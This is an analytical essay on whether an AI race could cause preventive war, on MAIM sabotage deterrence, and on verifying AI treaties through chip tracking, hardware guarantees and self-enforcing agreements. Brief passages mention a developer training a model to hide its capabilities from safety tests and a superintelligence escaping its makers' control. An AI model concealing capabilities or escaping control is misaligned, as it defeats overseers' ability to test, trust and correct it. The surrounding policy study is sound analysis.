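Bombing a rival's data centres could start a war that left both countries worse off than a deal would have. This is true of most wars, and in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight them anyway.

Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 on average to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if *p* is state A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. If A is stronger, it gets a bigger share, but the range doesn't disappear. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, A would accept any share above $60, and B would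 concede almost everything rather than fight.

The lack of a common authority explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose a costly fight over a cheaper deal. Fearon found two convincing explanations. (He also considered prizes that nobody can divide, but thought states could usually get round this by paying each other.)

One explanation is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their forces were better than the Russians assumed. If the Russians had known this too, they might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe an announcement, and Japan would have spoiled its war plan by explaining it. A government with a powerful cyber weapon has a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration shows the target which flaws to repair.

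The other explanation is a commitment problem. A state cannot make a promise credible if it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. A rising state might promise to keep its demands modest, but once it is strong it will want more. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. It may do so even if it does not expect its rival to invade later, because the terms of a future peace can be bad enough to justify war now. This can happen even when both states understand each other perfectly and neither is greedy by nature.

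In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it alone caused the First World War.

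### A slow shift and a fast one

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a shift in power leads to war when it is large and fast compared with the cost of fighting. Suppose A and B share something worth 100 a year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it for good, but the war would destroy a fifth of its value. B currently has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 56 a year to it (70 per cent of 80). Both expect the odds to reverse. Once they have, A could get 56 a year by fighting and will never settle for less, so B can count on at most 44 a year, which is less than the 56 it can expect from fighting now.

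If the odds reverse within a year, A can credibly offer B at most all 100 this year and 44 a year after that. If they reverse in equal steps over ten years, A can let B keep everything for those ten years, because A does better by waiting than by fighting while it is weak. The totals below assume that B values each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's.

| Time the shift takes | B fights now | The best deal A can credibly offer |
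|---|---|---|
| One year | 56 a year, 1,120 in total | 100 for one year, then 44 a year: 936 in total |
| Ten years | 56 a year, 1,120 in total | 100 for ten years, then 44 a year: about 1,330 in total |

B attacks if the shift is fast and accepts a deal if it is slow. In the fast case, A would promise B more than 44 a year to avoid the war, but B knows that nobody could enforce that promise.

For a single sudden shift between states that care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is *g*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *g* is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys. In the fast case *g* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and B attacks. With the same *d*, B would attack over any sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points, but each step in the slow case is only 4 points. B would still attack in the slow case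 if it were patient enough to discount the future by less than about 2.4 per cent a year.

Powell applies the same reasoning to pre-emptive war, in which each state fears that the other will strike first. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack, which is a sudden shift in power. Suppose striking first raises either side's chance of winning by *f*, being struck first lowers it by *f*, and war destroys a share *d* of the prize. No deal is safe when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, there is room for a deal when *f* is 10 percentage points but not when it is 15. Fearon could find no leaders who reasoned in quite this way, even in July 1914. He thinks the advantage of striking first mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

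A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers once called this "compensation" and expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. A country with a lead in AI could offer its rival chips or access to its best models, but it might be handing over a weapon, and it could not take back a model that the rival had copied.

Concessions can also shift power toward the state that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A government that is asked to give up chips or close data centres may also refuse because it expects further demands, even if it would accept the loss if none followed.

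### AI that speeds up its own development

Shifts in power between large countries usually take decades, because economies and armies grow slowly. AI could shorten this if better systems help engineers to build still better ones. Rendall and colleagues think this process may be in its early stages, since AI coding agents already play a large part in AI engineering. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. If power also shifted ten times faster, a change that would have taken fifty years would take five. In the example above, five years is the shortest gradual shift that B would accept without a war.

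Suppose the United States were a year from building superintelligence and promised China that it would never use it for coercion. Even if the president were sincere, nobody could hold the country to that promise once it had the power to break it. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory and concludes that problems like this create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before anyone has superintelligence.

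Experts disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time would be a long period when nobody knew how close rivals were to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Fearon's theory suggests a further objection. A fast race might leave less time for the bad guesses about a rival's strength that concern Kreps, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden and the commitment problem worse.

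### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

If war destroys half the prize or more, no shift can meet Powell's condition, because *g* cannot be more than 1. This is reassuring about nuclear powers, but it assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift. Suppose a nuclear war today would destroy four-fifths of the prize and give B an even chance of winning what was left. Fighting would be worth only 10 a year to B, or 200 in total. But if A's AI were about to let A disarm B with almost no destruction, B could expect only 100 for one last year if it didn't fight, and then nothing, so it would do better to fight.

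Much therefore depends on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. In his 2025 essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI could neither find and destroy all of a well-prepared rival's weapons nor build a perfect defence against them. Such an operation would be enormously complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, keep its command systems off computer networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country that AI had made far richer and stronger could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons and undermine societies from within.

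Pimpale's personal essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that an attacker with much better AI could find answers to the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent new ones. He estimates that an attacker would be ready two to five years after gaining a big enough lead. That estimate is a guess, but he has a point that the countermeasures Fearon lists help only if the defender can keep up. Even so, the attacker would be relying on an untested plan and could lose its cities if the plan failed.

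Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the doubts to conventional war. Good opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army cut off and encircled. AI might have identified the plan as the best available gamble, but it would still have been risky. Early military AI systems could also have blind spots that an enemy would look for.

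Speed might matter more than cleverness, for example if swarms of drones could overwhelm local defences, though Weisiger points out that each side in Ukraine has responded to the other's drones with jamming and even nets. Systems that give one side an advantage become the other's main targets, so an army would need factories to keep replacing them, however well its software planned the battle. He thinks AI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations, but even there it could not reliably reach systems disconnected from networks. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

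Weisiger concludes that the first country to use AGI militarily would gain less than many people expect, so a rival would have little reason to attack beforehand. His examples are most persuasive for AI that is much better than today's generals. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence that invented weapons nobody has thought of, and he accepts that no one can predict such weapons.

A state can also fear a rival's wealth without expecting an invasion. In his 1995 article, Fearon explained the 1991 Gulf War as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining great leverage over the oil market. A government could similarly fear a rival's economic dominance through AI, although leverage over prices is a poor reason to risk nuclear war.

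### What an attacker would need

A state could attack because of a mistaken belief, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that had ended years earlier. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that fear that AI would soon let a rival disarm its enemies could lead to an attack, even if no AI could do this.

Before striking, a rival would have to believe that superintelligence was close and would give its owner a large and lasting advantage, and many officials do not believe this. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them slower to guard against losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war over it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China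 seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model can become superintelligent.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI concludes from related research at RAND that officials need to know how powerful AI may become, but that telling them could also make an attack more likely.

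The rival would also need to see what was happening. IAPS thinks China probably could, because it has capable spies and American AI projects are not secure enough to keep them out. But stolen files might show how a company trains its models and not what the next model will be able to do, which an attacker would need to know before that model was finished.

Finally, the attack would have to work. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither country has nuclear weapons, while an American or Chinese attack on the other's data centres would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. The victim might also rebuild. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government going to war over what looks like harmless activity. They add that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the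 Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most systematic assessment of the risk of preventive war over AGI. They identified the variables that affect this risk and applied them to three scenarios, assuming that progress towards AGI continues. They judged that the absolute probability of war is low, and that if war did occur, the attacker would more likely be a state with AGI trying to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI trying to prevent one.

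That result fits the conditions above. A state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, and would probably be attacking a weaker opponent. But even such an attack is far from certain. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. The finding is a judgement based on scenarios, and no state has yet faced the choice.

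The dispute over Taiwan is especially dangerous because China could slow American AI development without attacking American territory. China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade or invasion would probably stop most of that production, which would hurt the United States more the more American companies relied on it. Chinese leaders who feared American superintelligence would therefore have another motive to act, and American leaders another reason to resist. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. The factories also make compromise harder because whoever controlled them would have a stronger position in the next dispute, which is the same reason Finland would not give up its islands.

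### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Because each state would expect this, none would make such a bid.

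MAIM is a form of self-help that serves some of the functions of law. It forbids a particular act and penalises it, without needing a treaty to create the rule or a court to decide that someone has broken it. Unlike the countermeasures that international law allows, the penalty could include force. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

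*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes this, arguing that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Supporters of MAIM can answer that a saboteur need not destroy everything, since a well-placed cyberattack could ruin an important training run. That might delay a project by some months, but Rendall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. A project that kept good backups and repaired its security would soon be running again.

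Cyber sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent, for the same reason that Japan could not reveal its war plan in 1904. A threat can deter only governments that know about it, but once they know how an attack works, they can protect themselves against it. Mueller adds that the victim of a covert attack may not know who carried it out, so it cannot easily deter sabotage by threatening revenge. Sabotage might then become routine. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that when they play only once, both sabotage each other. In that case the threat of sabotage has failed as a deterrent, even if the sabotage itself slows both projects.

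The RAND essay also objects that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage to provide the intelligence, and IAPS's view of American security gives them some support. Nuclear deterrence also worked without exact thresholds, as their defenders can point out, but everyone could recognise an invasion or a missile launch. An AI company can approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which looks worth a war, while a nervous rival might mistake an ordinary new model for a bid for dominance.

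A mistaken attack could escalate, because a government whose data centres had been hit would not know whether its missiles would be hit next. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Both measures would probably help, though governments tend to keep escalation plans secret, and many large data centres are already near towns.

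The threat could encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. The RAND essay argues that it would not deter a state able to reach superintelligence before its rival could respond. Other states could hide their projects or move them underground, which would make their progress harder to judge.

Critics of MAIM at RAND would rather reduce the gains from attacking. Their essay recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops them. This reduces *g* in Powell's condition, because a rival's breakthrough would change the balance of power less. A country that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack. It would also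 have less reason to demand that the rival stop, so this strategy does little about the danger that someone loses control of a superintelligence.

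## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

An agreement to hold back would deal with that danger more directly, but neither side would keep to it for long without knowing whether the other was doing the same. Checking that the other parties comply is called verification. It would be easy if states with nothing to hide let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but they almost never do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because of what else the inspectors would see. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how it is guarded and what other weapons are kept there. An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may therefore put the other in danger.

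### Between too little and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors state B, which could secretly arm. (The main results also hold when both can arm.) Let *t* be the chance that A would detect a violation. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: *t* must be high enough that B would not risk cheating. The minimum is higher if B could arm quickly or would gain a lot by it.
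- Security: *t* must be low enough that A would rather keep the deal than use what its inspectors have learned to attack B or outbuild it.

Suppose that peace is worth 100 to the two states together, and that B could get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal must give B at least 40, which leaves at most 60 for A. If inspections give A a chance *t* of detecting cheating, A would get 20 + 50*t* by breaking the deal and exploiting what it had learned. This is more than 60 once *t* exceeds 0.8. If a 60 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter B from cheating, any inspection scheme that gives A a chance between 60 and 80 per cent will work.

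Now suppose that B keeps its AI chips on a military base, so that inspectors also learn about its air defences. A's payoff from breaking the deal rises to 20 + 80*t*, and the highest safe value of *t* falls to 0.5. Inspections that B could safely accept would no longer satisfy A. The two states could still reach a deal if satellites and spies alone gave A its 60 per cent, since B would not have to admit inspectors. They could also design inspections that reveal less. If this cut the 80 to 60, the limit would rise to about 0.67, and a narrow range of inspections would again be acceptable to both states.

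In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could safely accept as much inspection as A wanted.

### Battleships, missiles and palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident of hearing about a new one. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had known how low British stocks were, they might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

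In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Negotiators later settled on much narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also came to suspect that their military objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect secrets.

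Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and protected Saddam. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened Saddam's safety. That is probably too confident, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

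The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases were, but nobody knows how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* reasonably points out that rivals must first be open to a deal. Domestic politics also matters. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book finds that uncertainty from changes of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

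### Finding the chips

An AI agreement would raise the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to check that the computing each country declares is what it claims to be and follows the rules. They would also have to check that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Large-scale here means thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months.

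The second job would start with each government declaring its AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would then visit to count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could begin at once. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. The inspectors would learn how many chips each site had without needing to see any models or code. But a full list of a country's data centres would help a rival planning to sabotage them.

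A count of declared chips misses undeclared ones. To find those, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, since few companies can make them, and compare output with what governments declare. They prefer this to searching for secret buildings because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a cheater might not need a large building. Tracking works less well for chips sold before anyone kept records, and smugglers could divert new ones.

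A chip could also help prove its location. Trusted servers around the world would send it a message and time the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. This check would be less intrusive than a visit because it would show only roughly where the chip is. However, anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and today's chips probably do not protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

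Governments can do some checking without a rival's permission. Satellites can spot large data centres and the power lines that feed them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds that power use, heat and network traffic give some clues about what is happening inside. These methods are ready now and good at exposing false declarations, but they cannot reliably show what a rival is computing. Hacking into the rival's networks might show this, but it could also look like the start of an attack.

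People inside a project know more than satellite images show. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need no new technology, and keeping their scope narrow can limit what staff disclose. But they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Other governments discovered much of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. A treaty would need something more dependable than a lucky defection.

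### Checking what the chips are doing

To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors must know how a data centre has used its chips. In one method, which resembles an audit, the owner records every job and inspectors check enough of the records to show that too little computing time is left over for a banned one. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 are left. A banned training run that needed a million chip-hours could be completed in just under three months using only the unaccounted hours. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent, it would take about fourteen months.

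To test the records, inspectors could rerun part of a declared job and see whether they get the same result. But they would need the company's code and data, which may be worth billions. The proposed solution is to let a machine see the secrets and tell the inspectors only the answer, much as the sensor did for the INF Treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, describe how this might work:

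1. Equipment in the company's data centre turns each batch of code and data into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the data, but the company cannot later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
2. The inspectors receive the strings.
3. The company sends the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
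4. Computers there check that the data match the strings, run the agreed tests and release only the results, such as whether the training run stayed under the cap.

Some leading AI chips can already produce the commitments through confidential computing, a feature that protects data even while the chip is working on it. Another option is to attach new devices to the cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take only months of focused effort to design and build, though nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install them everywhere.

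The scheme would miss anything that ran on undeclared chips. The neutral data centre would also be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, because a break-in could expose both sides' most valuable AI secrets. Coe and Vaynman think a trusted third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, but given Iraq's experience with the CIA, a government might doubt that the third party would stay neutral.

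Limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips is a cruder method that needs no access to code. When several groups train one model together, they must repeatedly exchange updates to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full exchange is 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of one megabyte per second, that takes more than two days, and ordinary training requires many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of text a second, plenty for answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones outside it. They think engineers could build this setup with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to watch the cables, and training methods that exchange updates less often would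 make the limit less effective.

If none of this gave enough confidence, the draft treaty would require owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Inspecting an idle chip reveals little secret information, so this nearly removes the trade-off, but the owners lose all the useful work the chips could have done.

### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would place a second processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. This processor could compare the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared and send inspectors a signed statement that the two matched, without showing them the model. It could also enforce a rule directly, for example by limiting how many other chips the AI chip could connect to. Scher and Thiergart estimated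 in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Each government would have to trust that nobody had hidden a back door in the device. Harack and colleagues note that checking the whole structure of a finished advanced chip is either impossible or destructive. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest several solutions. Rival countries could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if their results differed. Doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

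Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors take apart some finished devices. If they examine a random share *p* of all devices, the chance of finding at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Examining one in a thousand gives them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a 99 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 5,000. This protects well against a large secret training run but poorly against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a finished model, and inspectors would have only a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

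A device that can stop a chip from breaking a treaty could also be used to stop it for other reasons. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc designing the processor for another bloc's chips might include deliberate flaws that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. Chinese and American officials would hardly accept each other's devices given that risk. Even a design that everyone trusted would not cover the large stock of ordinary AI chips already in use. Owners would have to register these chips, add the devices where possible, or eventually scrap them.

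### Deployed models and small experiments

Rules about how people use a finished model are harder to check than rules about training. Suppose an agreement requires every powerful model to pass safety tests before release. Confidential computing could let one government run secret tests on another's model without either seeing the other's data, and a cryptographic commitment could show that the model in use is the one that passed. But passing is only good evidence of safety if the tests are reliable. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is still young, and a developer might train a model to hide what it can do. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal harm in advance.

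Scher and Thiergart would use strong security to keep a model's parameters inside a data centre under close inspection, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it. That could work for a chatbot, but an army will want its models in drones and command posts, where it would be least willing to admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years' work, but for much more capable systems it might be as hard as making them safe.

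Research that needs little hardware would escape almost all of these checks. A small team can test a better training method on a few chips, and no camera or power meter would show what it had found. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave such small-scale work alone, which protects ordinary science from intrusion. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unmonitored computing power. Interviews, whistleblowers and spies might reveal a large secret research effort, but they could not stop an idea from spreading.

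### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues estimate which agreements states could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Type of agreement | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the giver can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
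| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They published this in July 2025, and the five years start only once governments make the effort. Scher and Thiergart are a little more hopeful about the present, because physical access can often replace missing technology, but they too say most methods need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Several of these people worked on more than one of the reports, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

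Combining methods would raise the chance of catching a violation. Three independent checks that each had a 50 per cent chance would together have an 87.5 per cent chance. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: features in the chips, devices on the network, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But several of the technical methods rely on a trusted data centre to analyse the results, and a cheat who corrupted it might defeat all of those methods.

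### Missiles and AI compared

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 weapons technologies to explain why states have managed to control some and not others. They focus on two features. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

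Long-range missiles became easier to limit by agreement as they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both as part of a proposed freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the SALT talks. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better satellites, but both changes probably helped.

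It is harder to tell whether nuclear fuel is meant for weapons, because the same plants can supply reactors and bombs. But those plants are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a country can let inspectors in without showing them much else. With satellites, it became difficult both to identify weapons and to inspect them without exposing other activities. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses used satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons and failed each time.

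Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the dead zone, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose other secrets. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and inspectors who read it could learn about many other weapons and products. Of the five technologies they place in the zone, only biotechnology has a major treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody can properly verify compliance with it.

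But their verdict is about military uses of AI, and a cap on the size of all training runs would not require inspectors to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s: the great powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles. That would have been far too expensive. An AI cap would also sacrifice civilian benefits, but only those that depend on the largest systems. Vaynman and Volpe's data also leave out components such as microprocessors, so their study does not directly test a treaty based on chips. However, they think most such components would be just as hard to separate from civilian life, and no agreement on them exists.

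The optimistic case depends on those chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and the sites that use many of them are large, consume a lot of electricity and are mostly privately owned. Governments can make inspections safer by keeping these sites away from military bases, as Harack and colleagues recommend. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier study by Baker, notes that nuclear inspectors already had to monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets and track dual-use items across whole countries. Baker thought governments would be less willing to accept expensive checks for AI than for nuclear weapons while AI seemed less urgent.

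The pessimistic case is that chips will matter less each year. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, one that takes 5,000 chips today would take 625 in three years. Inspectors would have to visit more and smaller sites, and each extra visit could expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. American export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make chips harder to track without Chinese cooperation. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for a world with rapid progress in methods and training spread over many sites, so the problem may be manageable. But as armies put AI into more of their systems, there will be more secrets near the chips, and the range of conditions in which a deal is possible may shrink before engineers finish building the tools it would need.

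Vaynman and Volpe advise regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other governments can often see an attack, and nobody has to open a data centre to prove that it happened. Vaynman and Volpe admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding late might be tolerable after a cyberattack on a bank, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that had already escaped its makers' control.

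## Agreements that enforce themselves

Detecting a violation helps only if some government wants to respond. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because it expects to do worse by cheating or leaving, given how the others would respond. The economist Scott Barrett developed the idea for environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he writes that their essential feature is that no third party can enforce them.

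A dispute over steel tariffs shows how a trade agreement can enforce itself. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and it kept them after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The organisation's rules then allowed the European Union to respond with tariffs on American goods. The European Union chose products such as citrus fruit from Florida, where the previous presidential election had been very close. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat was believable because the European tariffs would have hurt only their target. He adds that neither side considered leaving the organisation because both valued membership too much.

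### When patience is enough

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year. Each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. Let *T* be a state's yearly payoff when it races and the other holds back, *C* its payoff when both hold back, and *R* its payoff when both race. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much it values a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now.

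A state that never cheats gets *C* every year, which is worth *C* / (1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets *T* this year and *R* in every later year, which is worth *T* + δ*R* / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*).

With the payoffs used earlier (4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for a mutual race), δ must be at least one half for restraint to last. Most governments would easily meet that threshold if they expected the game to continue. But δ also depends on how likely they think another round is. A government that sees only a 40 per cent chance of another round has a δ of at most 0.4, which is too low to keep it from cheating.

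The result may not help with AI, because a rival cannot punish a cheat whose breakout wins for good. The cheat then collects *T* every year instead of *C*, and no amount of patience makes restraint the better choice. If a breakout is decisive only with probability *d*, and otherwise leads to a lasting race, the condition becomes δ(1 − *d*) ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*). With the same payoffs and a δ of 0.95, restraint fails once *d* is above about 47 per cent. People who doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive therefore have good reason to be more hopeful about treaties.

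Another weakness of the threat to race for ever is that racing also hurts the injured state, which gets 2 a year instead of 3. Both sides would soon prefer to forgive and start again, and a government that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from breaking the agreement. One of Barrett's models from 1994 therefore allows only renegotiation-proof agreements, in which the parties would not want to drop the punishment when the time came.

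For example, the state that cheated might have to hold back for a year while the injured state raced. The injured state would receive a payoff of 4 that year, so it would not want to waive the punishment. With the payoffs above, both states would follow this rule if δ were at least one half. The rule is sensible for tariffs, but with AI it would require a government that might be months from a breakthrough to stop work while its rival pulled ahead, and the rival's new lead might be decisive.

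### An agreement with a clock

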